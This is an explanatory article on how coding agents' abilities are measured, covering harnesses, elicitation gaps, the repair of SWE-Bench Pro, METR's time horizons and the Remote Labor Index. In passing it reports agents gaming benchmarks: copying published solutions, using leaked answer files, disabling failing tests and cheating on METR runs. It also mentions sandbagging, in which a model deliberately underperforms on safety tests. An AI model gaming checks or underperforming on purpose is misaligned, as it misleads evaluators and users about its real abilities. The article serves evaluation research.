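# How much professional work coding agents can complete, and how their setup changes the answer

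## Coding agents, harnesses and elicitation

A coding agent is a language model working inside software that lets it read files, run commands and test its own work. A person describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent searches the project, changes the code and reports back. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. Earlier tools completed the line a programmer was typing or, later, wrote a whole function on request. An agent can turn a reported problem into a finished change without further human input.

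People disagree a lot about how much professional work coding agents can complete. Some of the disagreement is about facts, but some may arise because people have tried the same model in quite different setups. A model can pass or fail the same task depending on the software around it, its instructions and the time it is allowed.

### What the model does and what the harness adds

A language model takes in text and produces text. By itself, it keeps no memory between calls and has no loop. It "answers one prompt and stops," according to Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). The model can write "run the tests", but the tests don't run until another program acts on that text.

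The harness is a program that extends the model with prompts hidden from the user and tools the model can call, as the software developer Simon Willison describes it in *How coding agents work*. For programming, the important additions are file search, file editing, a command line, test runs, some form of memory and a rule for when to stop.

Many sources use "scaffold" to mean the same thing as "harness". Hugging Face uses "scaffolding" for what the model works from (instructions, tool descriptions) and "harness" for the program that runs the loop, but it also records the broader use, in which the harness is everything except the model. The broader use is more useful for asking how much a model's surroundings contribute. An "evaluation harness" is a separate system that hands out test tasks and grades the results.

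### One bug, in a chat window and in an agent

In an invented example, a small London hotel's booking program records every arrival and departure as midnight. The program bills a guest for two nights when they stay three, from the Friday of the last weekend in March to the Monday. It counts nights by subtracting arrival from departure, dividing by 24 hours and dropping the remainder. The clocks go forward that Sunday, so the three nights last only 71 hours and the program counts two.

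The hotel's part-time programmer pastes the function into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The model suggests a sensible rewrite that compares calendar dates instead of counting hours. The programmer copies it over the old code and closes the window without running anything.

The rewrite is also wrong, because another file, which the programmer never pasted, stores all times in UTC. Midnight on that Monday in London is 11 p.m. on Sunday in UTC, so the code counts Friday to Sunday, two nights instead of three, and the hotel will undercharge again next March.

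Now the programmer gives the same complaint to the same model inside an agent, started in the project's folder.

1. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a description of each tool, the name of the current folder and the complaint, and sends it to the model.
2. The model's output is a request to search the project for "nights". The harness runs the search and adds the results to the text.
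3. On the next call, with the longer text, the model requests the billing file. The harness returns its contents.
4. The model requests a new test for a stay from that Friday to that Monday. The harness writes the file and runs it. The test expects 3 and gets 2, so the agent has reproduced the bug.
5. The model requests the edit it suggested in the chat window, comparing calendar dates. The harness makes the edit and reruns the test. The answer is still 2.
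6. With that failure now in the text, the model requests a search for the code that stores booking times, and the results show the UTC setting. It requests a second edit, which converts both times to London time before comparing dates. The test gets 3.
7. The model requests the project's whole test suite, in case the edit has broken something else. Everything passes.
8. The next output contains no tool request, only a message explaining the change. The harness shows the message and waits for the programmer.

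The model made the same mistake both times, but in the agent a test exposed it. In the chat window, the person had to choose what the model saw, copy its answer to the machine and decide whether to check it, all of which the harness does in an agent, and did not do this very well. Willison (2025) called agents a "genuine step change" in how useful models are for producing working code, and pointed to this ability to run the code and correct errors.

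### Inside the loop

Coding agents differ in detail but work in much the same way. Michael Bolin (2026) describes the process for OpenAI's agent in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The model responds with either a final message or a request for a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until a response contains no request. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes three phases that blend together: gathering context, taking action and verifying results.

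The model proposes actions but never touches the hotel's files directly. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the harness may check a proposed action, refuse it or ask a person for permission before executing it. The survey describes an agent as a model plus a harness, and gives the harness six responsibilities: turning raw output such as logs into something the model can use, selecting what goes into each prompt, scheduling the steps, carrying out actions, storing files and history, and checking or restraining what happens. A weakness in any of these could have made the hotel fix fail. If the harness had no way to run tests, for example, the agent would have stopped after the first edit and confidently reported success, even though the bill was wrong.

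At step 6, the failed edit could influence the model only because the harness had sent the whole history again. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) show the same thing in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, where another agent, Qwen Code, fixes a bug and every call carries all the earlier reasoning, tool requests and results. The text therefore keeps growing, but a model can take in only a limited amount at one step. This limit, called the context window, is counted in tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes and by which providers price its use. Bolin notes that an agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request, which may exhaust the window. Codex therefore compacts the conversation past a certain length, replacing it with a shorter version. If that version omitted the line about UTC, the agent could repeat its first mistake.

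According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude, the company's model, stops an ordinary session when it judges that the task is complete or that it needs more context. That judgment can be wrong, so the person still checks the result. Harnesses can also set hard limits on steps, tokens or time. If the hotel's agent had hit such a limit after step 5, the run would have been recorded as a failure, even though one more search would have led to success.

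The harness controls an agent's context, tools, retries and stopping, so a test score measures the model and harness together. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that testing any agent means evaluating "the harness and the model working together". In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that people read the same score as a measure of the model, of the field's progress and of the agent, and that only the last reading is well defined. They also make the broader claim that on long tasks the harness often matters more than the choice among leading models, but controlled experiments have produced conflicting results on this.

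### Elicitation and the elicitation gap

An agent's setup is the harness plus whatever the user supplies: the task description, tests, access to files and services, a budget of time and tokens, and supervision. Two programmers using the same agent have different setups if one writes "billing is broken" and the other writes "this stay should come to three nights".

Elicitation means finding a setup in which a model performs as well as it can. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), lists the usual techniques. Some are simple, such as giving the model access to a command line or a prompt that encourages it to break the task down. Others use more compute, such as generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of the model criticize each other's work.

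The elicitation gap is the best result found for a model on a set of tasks, minus its result on the same tasks in a stated default setup. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks once each and solves 46 in the default setup, which has a one-hour limit and no way to run tests. A team then spends two weeks improving the setup. They let the agent run tests, raise the limit to four hours and add an instruction to reproduce each bug before editing. The model now solves 63 tasks, so the elicitation gap is 17 percentage points.

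Elicitation gap = 63% − 46% = 17 percentage points

The 63 is the best result found so far, and the best possible result may be much higher. If another team reaches 70, the gap grows from 17 points to 24, even though the model hasn't changed. The 46 depends on what someone chose as the default, and a weak default makes the gap larger. The gap also doesn't account for cost, and a four-hour run can use far more tokens than a one-hour run.

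If a team tries twenty setups on the same 100 tasks and reports the top score, part of that score is luck. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore recommends tuning on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. The paper comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which links government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and keeping 20–30% unseen for the final test. Poor elicitation can thus hide an ability when the team puts in too little effort, or inflate it when the setup is overfitted to the test tasks.

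### Why a failure shows less than a success

If an agent fixes the hotel's billing bug, we know that its model can fix that bug in at least one setup, but if it fails, we know only that the model failed in this setup on this attempt. Most of the difficulty in measuring coding agents follows from this asymmetry.

An agent can score without solving the task by looking up the answer online, finding a solution file left in the test environment or disabling the test that fails. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to check for all three. One success is also weak evidence of reliability. An agent that solves a task 75% of the time has only about a 42% chance of solving it three times in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

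Some failures reveal less than others about what an agent can do. In its 2024 guidelines, the evaluation organization METR distinguishes "spurious" failures from "real" ones. Spurious failures have easy, general fixes. For example, the harness may have accidentally cut off the task instructions, or the agent may have submitted an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. METR advises fixing such failures and rerunning the task, or even counting the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a tricky technical concept. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may hurt performance on others. An agent that checks every step carefully may run out of tokens before it finishes, but telling it to hurry would cause errors on other tasks.

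METR offered this sorting as informed guesswork and had not tested whether failures fall into these groups. The groups are also less distinct than their labels suggest, because METR's "real" failures include some that a better harness would prevent, if someone could work out how to build it.

Failures are still useful evidence. If ten competent teams try ten very different setups and all fail, the most likely explanation is that the model cannot do the task or that the task itself is broken. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task on every one of many attempts, the cause is most often a faulty specification or grader. There is no accepted measure of how hard someone tried, so how much weight to give a failure remains a matter of judgement.

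### Who needs to know

The asymmetry matters most to safety evaluators, because they usually want to show that a model cannot do something, such as carry out a cyberattack. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that yields an upper bound on how a model will score on some measure of risk once deployed. If the evaluators use a weak setup, the score is too low to serve as that bound. METR gives reasons to expect that others will get better results from the model than the evaluators did. People who steal the model, or the laboratory's own staff, might retrain it, and a large public will try many more prompts and tools than any test team. The developer might also have adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test.

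Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, developers of the most advanced models should elicit their models' capabilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. They should also test with the tools and harness of expected use, and guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

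Buyers can overestimate or underestimate what an agent will do for them. A company that reads "63%" in an advertisement and installs the default setup should expect something nearer 46%. Another company might try the default, see it fail and decide that the technology is not ready, when two weeks of work would have changed that conclusion. Performance can also change for existing users, because harnesses are updated often, sometimes without the user's approval. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that programmers who see their agent get worse after such an update consistently blame the model.

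### Three questions that people run together

"How good are coding agents?" can mean at least three things: what an agent can complete alone, how much faster or better a person works with the agent than without it (uplift), and what people believe about either.

An agent that finishes most of its tasks alone may save nobody any time if checking the result takes as long as doing the work, but one that rarely finishes a task may still help a lot by finding the right file in a minute. People's beliefs about an agent can also differ from both how much it completes and how much it helps. The hotel's programmer, for example, ended the chat thinking the bug was fixed, and by the following April may be telling colleagues that AI cannot handle dates.

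Automatically graded tasks, jobs judged by professionals and reports from large projects are mainly evidence of what agents can complete, including how long a task they can manage. Randomized trials, in which chance decides whether a developer may use AI on a task, are the most direct evidence on uplift. Company records are weaker evidence because so much else changes in a company at the same time. Surveys and forecasts show what people believe, and developers' survey answers that they work faster are also beliefs unless their work has been timed.

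## Software tasks that a computer can grade

Most published scores for coding agents come from checkable tasks, whose results a program can grade, usually by running tests. Such grading is cheap and fast, and two teams that grade the same code should get the same result. Scores are usually reported either as a pass rate on a fixed set of tasks or as a time horizon, which expresses an agent's success as an amount of skilled human working time. By late 2026 both measures had nearly run out of tasks hard enough to challenge the strongest agents, and a lot of recent effort has gone into repairing old tasks and writing longer ones.

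### How a repository benchmark works

The best-known benchmarks follow the pattern of SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real projects on GitHub, a site where programmers store code and report bugs. The agent gets a bug report and a copy of the project from just before somebody fixed the bug. When the agent stops, a grading program runs the tests that came with the original fix, and the agent has not seen those tests. The task counts as solved only if every test listed for it passes.

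If the hotel's booking program were public, its billing bug could become such a task. The agent would get the complaint about the guest who stayed three nights and paid for two. Some of the hidden tests, such as one for that Friday-to-Monday stay in March, would fail on the old code and pass after a correct fix. Others, such as one for an ordinary stay in May, would pass both before and after. The agent would score zero if its fix corrected the March bill but caused an error in the May one.

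*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instruction passes and every other solution fails. This standard is hard to meet. The hidden test might call a function named "count_nights" when the complaint never mentions that name, so an agent that fixes the bug correctly in a function called "nights_between" would fail. Or the only new test might cover that one weekend in March, so an agent could pass by adding a night to that stay, and the hotel would undercharge again the next year.

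### From SWE-bench Verified to SWE-Bench Pro

In 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench from which human annotators had removed tasks with unclear reports or unfair tests. In August 2025 a commenter replying to tdo (2025) in the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* put the best SWE-bench score at 75%, up from about 64% that April. The leading agents later reached the ceiling of Verified, and many of its bugs were so old that models might have seen the fixes during training. In 2026 OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured what the best models could do.

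SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be the harder successor. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 actively maintained projects, written in Python, Go and JavaScript or TypeScript. The original fixes often span several files. Each task has a human-written specification that gives the problem, the requirements and the names the new code should use. Supplying the names avoids the "count_nights" problem, at least when the specification is complete.

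In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken. The answers are also public, because the projects are public. With open network access, one leading model copied the published solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. When Dan and colleagues blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those 351. The other 114 account for about 16 percentage points of its pass rate on the 731-task benchmark.

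A separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, reported an even larger effect for one model. With the leaks closed, 186 passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Without help, the first model could solve about two-thirds of the copied tasks, so copying doesn't always mean the model couldn't have done the work. The amount of copying also varies a lot between models and setups. When Dan and colleagues later ran Claude Opus 5 with the network open, it contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs. But a score on the original SWE-Bench Pro is hard to interpret without knowing whether the agent could go online.

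### Repairing two-thirds of a benchmark

SWE-Bench Pro V2, published in October 2026, came from checking all 731 tasks. In the main round, one language model compared each instruction with its hidden tests and reference solution. Another read the failed runs of four agent setups and judged whether the model or the task caused each failure. Together these audits flagged 200 tasks. Then 23 professional software engineers spent 404 hours deciding whether each flag was right.

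The engineers required each instruction to mention every behavior the hidden tests check, though not how to program it. To make the two match, they changed only the instructions, never the tests, and they threw out any task whose tests were wrong. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then wrote a solution from the revised instruction alone. The revision went into the benchmark only if that solution passed.

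Across earlier rounds and a final review of the whole set, the team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and removed 89, leaving 642. The 480 affected tasks make up 66% of the original set. The repairs vary a lot in importance. For 223 tasks, the team changed only the files used for grading, often to stop the grading program from running far more tests than it needed.

Most of the defects could make correct work fail. In 247 tasks the main defect was in the grading program or the test environment, in 141 the tests checked for something missing from the instruction, and in 15 the instruction and the tests contradicted each other. Only 56 tasks had defects that made them too easy, because the instruction included part of the answer or the tests were too weak.

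One task required the agent to list the applications installed on a Mac. The instruction implied that the agent should use the name of an application's folder if its proper name was unreadable, so two setups reported "Sample.app". The hidden test accepted only "Sample". No setup had solved the task before the team repaired the instruction to mention dropping the ".app" ending, but all five systems that the team tried afterward solved it. Of 27 repaired instructions that the team followed up, 18 belonged to tasks that every earlier setup had failed, and people had been counting those failures against the models. All the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18 tasks.

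### What 99.4% means

For the new scores, Dan and colleagues blocked the agents from reaching anything online except the model. They also graded each change in a fresh copy of the project, so nothing else the agent had done to its environment could affect the result. Each agent had 50 minutes per task. Claude Opus 5, running in Claude Code, solved 638 of the 642 tasks (99.4%).

The team also selected a Hard split of 51 tasks, each of which at least two of five model families had failed. Some of the results are below. The mini-swe-agent harness gives the model a command line and no other tools.

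| Model | Harness | All 642 tasks | Hard split (51 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% | 88.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% | 52.9% |

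The benchmark can no longer rank the systems at the top of this table. Opus 5 failed four tasks and Fable 5.1 failed six, a difference that could easily be luck. Dan and colleagues say that small gaps among the strongest systems do not reflect differences in capability, and that even the Hard split cannot separate the top four.

The set is still useful for testing cheaper models and for comparing cost or harnesses. In the team's own comparison, the harness mostly changed the cost. The set can also help detect faults in a new version of an agent. If the new version fails a task that every recent system solves, something has probably gone wrong with the agent.

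In the lower rows, Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Sonnet 5 on the full set but scores almost 30 points lower on the Hard split. The percentages imply that Gemini failed about 33 tasks, 21 of them hard, while Sonnet failed about 44, only 6 of them hard. Most of Sonnet's failures were therefore on tasks that were easy for other models. The scores don't show why, but they suggest that the order of tasks from easiest to hardest can differ between models.

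The 99.4% also calls for some caution, for two reasons. First, all the projects and their fixes were public before the models were trained, so a model may remember them even with the network cut off. Second, the team looked for faulty tasks using failed runs from two models, one of which was Opus 5. Human engineers checked every flag, so the audit did not simply delete the model's mistakes, but it was less likely to find defects that caused only other models to fail.

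Even with a discount for both, the best agents now almost always succeed within an hour when given a clear written specification for a change to an existing project and tests that fairly represent it. This doesn't mean that they can do 99% of professional programming. Once agents reach a benchmark's maximum score, it can't show how much more they could do.

### Measuring difficulty in human time

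METR tries to avoid this by rating tasks by how long they take humans, a scale with no upper limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method's four steps.

METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4) = 2).

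METR chooses a suitable harness using a separate, smaller set of tasks, then runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and correct the scores for those runs.

The third step is to fit a curve to the results. An agent usually completes short tasks and fails long ones, and METR models the change with a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. METR assumes that each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. Log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the chance of success. They are zero when p is 50%, positive above that and negative below it.

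Finally, METR finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, which it calls the time horizon. METR's original figure for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

The two hours refer to how long the tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 can work on its own. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their own working time is much shorter. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of roughly that length, rather than being even on each one. It always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who gives an agent the same kind of two-hour job every week may therefore see it succeed nearly every time, or almost never.

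### Why the horizon shrinks if you want reliability

A 50% chance of success is poor for most work, so people often ask for the horizon at 80%. The 80% horizon is shorter, by an amount that depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical agent might have a 50% horizon of 10 hours and log-odds of success that fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles.

The log-odds of success are 0 at 50% and ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.39 at 80%. Halving a task's length raises the log-odds by 0.6, so reaching 80% takes about 2.3 halvings (1.39 / 0.6 ≈ 2.3), which divides the length by about 5 (2^2.3 ≈ 4.9). The 80% horizon is therefore about a fifth of the 50% horizon, or 2 hours.

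| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 hour 15 minutes | 86% |
| 2 hours 30 minutes | 77% |
| 5 hours | 65% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 20 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

The measured figures are close to this. When GPT-5 came out, tdo noted that METR gave it an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had an 80% horizon of 20 minutes and a 50% horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes, 4.6 times as long.

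The table also shows that the success rate falls gradually beyond the horizon. The invented agent still completes nearly a quarter of the tasks that would take a person a full working week. Somebody who tries it on a few very long tasks will probably see both a success and several failures, which is one reason people can form opposite impressions of the same agent.

The same calculation gives a horizon of about 3 minutes at 99% success, but that figure is too unreliable to use. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the answer. This seems wise given how many broken tasks turned up in SWE-Bench Pro.

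### The trend up to early 2026

METR introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, recalculates the horizons using 228 tasks, up from 170. On the new set, the GPT-4 models of 2023 had horizons of under 4 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, reached an hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, reached 5 hours and 20 minutes.

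The growth rate depends on the starting date. The doubling time was still about 196 days over the whole period since 2019, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The choice of tasks also mattered. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days instead of 131. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% between the two versions, to more than three and a half hours, although the model was the same.

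By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely. In February METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the estimate literally. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the interval was so wide because the model solved nearly every task, which left the estimate dependent on the few remaining long ones. Cotra had guessed in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, but by March thought this much too conservative. In May METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

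### METR's November 2026 update

METR responded with a new suite of longer, harder tasks with checkable answers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach horizons of up to 27 hours on these tasks, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold for a doubling time of seven months.

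The new rate is about 110 days per doubling, somewhat slower than the 89 days METR calculated in January for models since 2024. The update therefore doesn't show further acceleration, but it does show that fast growth continued after the old tasks could no longer measure it, which was uncertain in the spring.

Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with people on METR's coding and optimization tasks, where a program can score how good a result is. The models usually matched or beat the skilled humans tested. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on fitting a curve to task lengths.

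The suite now also includes more open-ended work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, models remain weaker on tasks that need judgment than on coding, so the 27-hour figure shouldn't be read as covering both kinds of task.

If the success rate falls with task length about as steeply as it did for GPT-5, a model with a 27-hour horizon would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. This is an extrapolation, and the slope may well differ for newer models and longer tasks.

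### How far to trust the numbers

The weakest part of the measurement is the data on how long tasks take people. Skilled people who will spend several days on a test task are hard to find and expensive to pay. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, estimates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. In the January suite, people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. METR also estimates that the tasks it added in November would take people far longer.

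METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known, although it may come from only a few attempts or from an informed guess. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026), a LessWrong post, reanalyzed METR's data and carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation to test how much errors in the human times matter.

The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves moved much more:

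- Including the uncertainty in human times widened their confidence intervals by 14%.
- Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. If only the people who finish a task count, the task looks shorter than it would be for a typical skilled person.
- A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3.

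If that last factor of 2.3 also applies to the new suite, the true value behind "27 hours" could be from about 12 to 62 hours. That is a wide range for anyone who wants to know whether an agent can do a two-day job. It matters less for forecasting, because a factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current rate.

The trend is more reliable than the level because most errors of this kind shift all the horizons together, which moves the line up or down without changing its slope. An error that grows or shrinks with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests one possible error that cannot be tested with the public data. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the long tasks would look shorter than they should relative to the short ones, and real progress would be faster than the measured trend.

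Equal steps on the scale may also not be equal increases in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, though METR's assumption holds up fairly well outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

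The best models went through this flat stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may be due more to the tasks than to the models. The flat stretch can't explain the growth since then, from about one hour to more than 20, because that growth happened on a more reliable part of the scale.

### Are the tasks too tidy?

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success. Real work often has neither. METR's early-2025 paper listed other ways in which its tasks differ from real ones: a computer can score them all, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely tight, single mistakes seldom ruin the result, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR also rated the tasks for "messiness" on 16 factors, and no model of the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. *Against the METR graph*, by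 the writer Nathan Witkin, is the sharpest published criticism of the tasks as unrealistic, and it argues that this should have been the headline result.

Witkin also thinks the human times are too long. METR paid its testers by the hour, with bonuses for speed that most of them could not expect to win. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, the testers spent between 25% and 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer (which may partly explain Fithian's flat stretch). On some problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the outside testers. At that ratio, work that takes an outsider 27 hours would take an insider about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

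METR accepts much of this. On its method page, it calls the tasks much "cleaner" than real work and says that agents did worse on messier tasks. It also reports that agents' performance drops substantially when their work is scored holistically instead of automatically. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little knowledge of the project could finish in two hours. It also says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work.

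METR's defense is mainly about the trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. Its original paper pointed out that even a tenfold error in the absolute numbers would not change the forecast much. At the current rate, numbers that are ten times too high would make the forecast about one year too early.

Witkin replies that the errors vary by task. A specialist might finish a "long" task in a fraction of the time but save almost no time on a short one. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower than METR's, and real progress slower. ErnestScribbler worries about the same kind of error in the opposite direction, and nobody can say which is larger without better human data on long tasks.

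The objection is strongest when people use the horizon to measure what an agent can do at work. An experienced programmer who reads "27 hours" and hands over three days of their own work has misunderstood the number. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a related argument using data on work inside OpenAI and Google, where the horizons are far shorter.

Witkin goes too far, though, in concluding that we can learn almost nothing from the graph. The 30% figure describes models that had horizons of about an hour or less on the tidy tasks, and those models are long out of date. Tidiness also doesn't explain why each generation completes longer tasks than the last under the same rules. The most defensible reading is that agents are improving very fast at well-specified work, and that the amount of untidy work they can do is smaller and has to be measured another way.

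### What automatic grading cannot show

A test can only check what its author thought to check. In one SWE-Bench Pro task, the agent had to build a cache, which stores recent results so a program doesn't have to repeat work. The hidden tests covered only error handling, so a cache that never stored or returned anything would have passed. Dan and colleagues discarded that task and 32 others because their tests were too weak. They found these tasks only by having 23 engineers look for problems, and most teams that run tests on an agent's code don't have that many engineers available to do this.

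Even good tests leave out most of what a reviewer would care about. Two fixes for the hotel's bug could both return three nights and get the same grade, even if one is a short change in the right place and the other is 300 lines of code that will be hard to understand later. Tests also don't measure whether the change was worth making.

Much of the work in these tasks is done before the agent starts. The V2 engineers repaired 119 instructions that had unstated requirements, and most needed only a short addition, such as an exact value, a name or an order. In an ordinary job, nobody adds these details in advance, so the programmer has to notice that something is missing and ask, or guess well. The V2 scores don't measure this skill because the engineers had removed the need for it.

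Checkable tasks may also make progress look more general than it is. AI companies train models by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers. This works best when a computer can check the answers, so models get the most practice on the tasks that are easiest to grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

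## Whole jobs judged by professionals

Suppose the London hotel now wants a web page where guests can look around a floor plan and choose a room. A test can check that clicking Room 4 opens the booking form for Room 4, but not whether the plan looks like the building or whether the page is good enough to show customers. The owner needs all of this before paying, and if the page is only nine-tenths right, somebody still has to finish it.

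Researchers therefore ask people to grade jobs like this one. Some have evaluators compare agents' work with a professional's, and METR has asked people who run software projects whether they would accept agents' code. Agents usually score lower with human graders than on tests, though one of these human-graded scores has risen very fast since late 2025.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that human professionals had already completed. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, who sold the researchers samples of their past jobs. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000, which raised the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

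The agent gets a written brief, a folder of input files (such as sketches, photographs or data) and a list of the file formats that the evaluators can open. It may work in any harness.

Evaluators then compare the agent's files with the professional's, from the position of a reasonable client. They choose one of three verdicts:

1. The agent's work is worse, and the client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work does, and the client would accept it.
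3. The client would accept it, and it is better overall than the professional's.

Three evaluators judge each project independently, and the majority decides. The published score, the automation rate, is the share of projects that get the second or third verdict.

Mazeika and colleagues first tried a detailed checklist for each project but dropped it because a design could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards.

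The standard is demanding because freelancers who sell samples of their work probably don't pick their worst. But the choice of projects makes the test easier, since the index includes only those whose brief and files contain everything the agent would need and leaves out jobs that involve talking to the client or working in a team. Like the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the index doesn't test whether an agent notices that something is missing and asks for it.

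### How much of the index is coding

Programming makes up a minority of the work. The projects cover 23 of the 64 kinds of work on Upwork's list, including architecture, product design, audio and video production, and game development. The coding projects include web pages, games and interactive charts. Mazeika and colleagues excluded back-end development, the part of a program that runs out of the user's sight, because evaluators could not easily judge it in their web-based viewer. The index could therefore have included the hotel's floor-plan page but not its billing bug.

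A score of 41% therefore doesn't mean that an agent can do 41% of programming jobs. The index is still useful evidence about coding agents because an agent with only a command line often has to write a program to make a drawing or a video. The index also measures whether an agent can complete a job to a standard a client would accept, something a hidden test suite doesn't measure.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

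In October 2025 the best agent, a commercial product called Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, completed 41.3%, according to Anthropic's product page for the model. The table shows these and other scores, with the number of projects each percentage implies.

| Agent or model | Reported | Score | Projects out of 240 | Stated setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
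| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 0.8% | 2 | Scale AI's harness for using a computer through its screen |
| GPT-5 | October 2025 | 1.7% | 4 | OpenHands harness, with a command line |
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | Manus product |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | Highest available effort |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | Highest available effort |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | Highest available effort |
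| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | High effort |

Anthropic's table doesn't list the harness, the software around the model, so it can't show how much of the rise since 2025 came from better models and how much from better harnesses. GPT-5 did twice as well with a command line as with a screen, but the difference was only two projects. Fable 5.2 might also do better than 41.3%, because "high" is not its top setting for effort, which controls how much work a model puts into a task.

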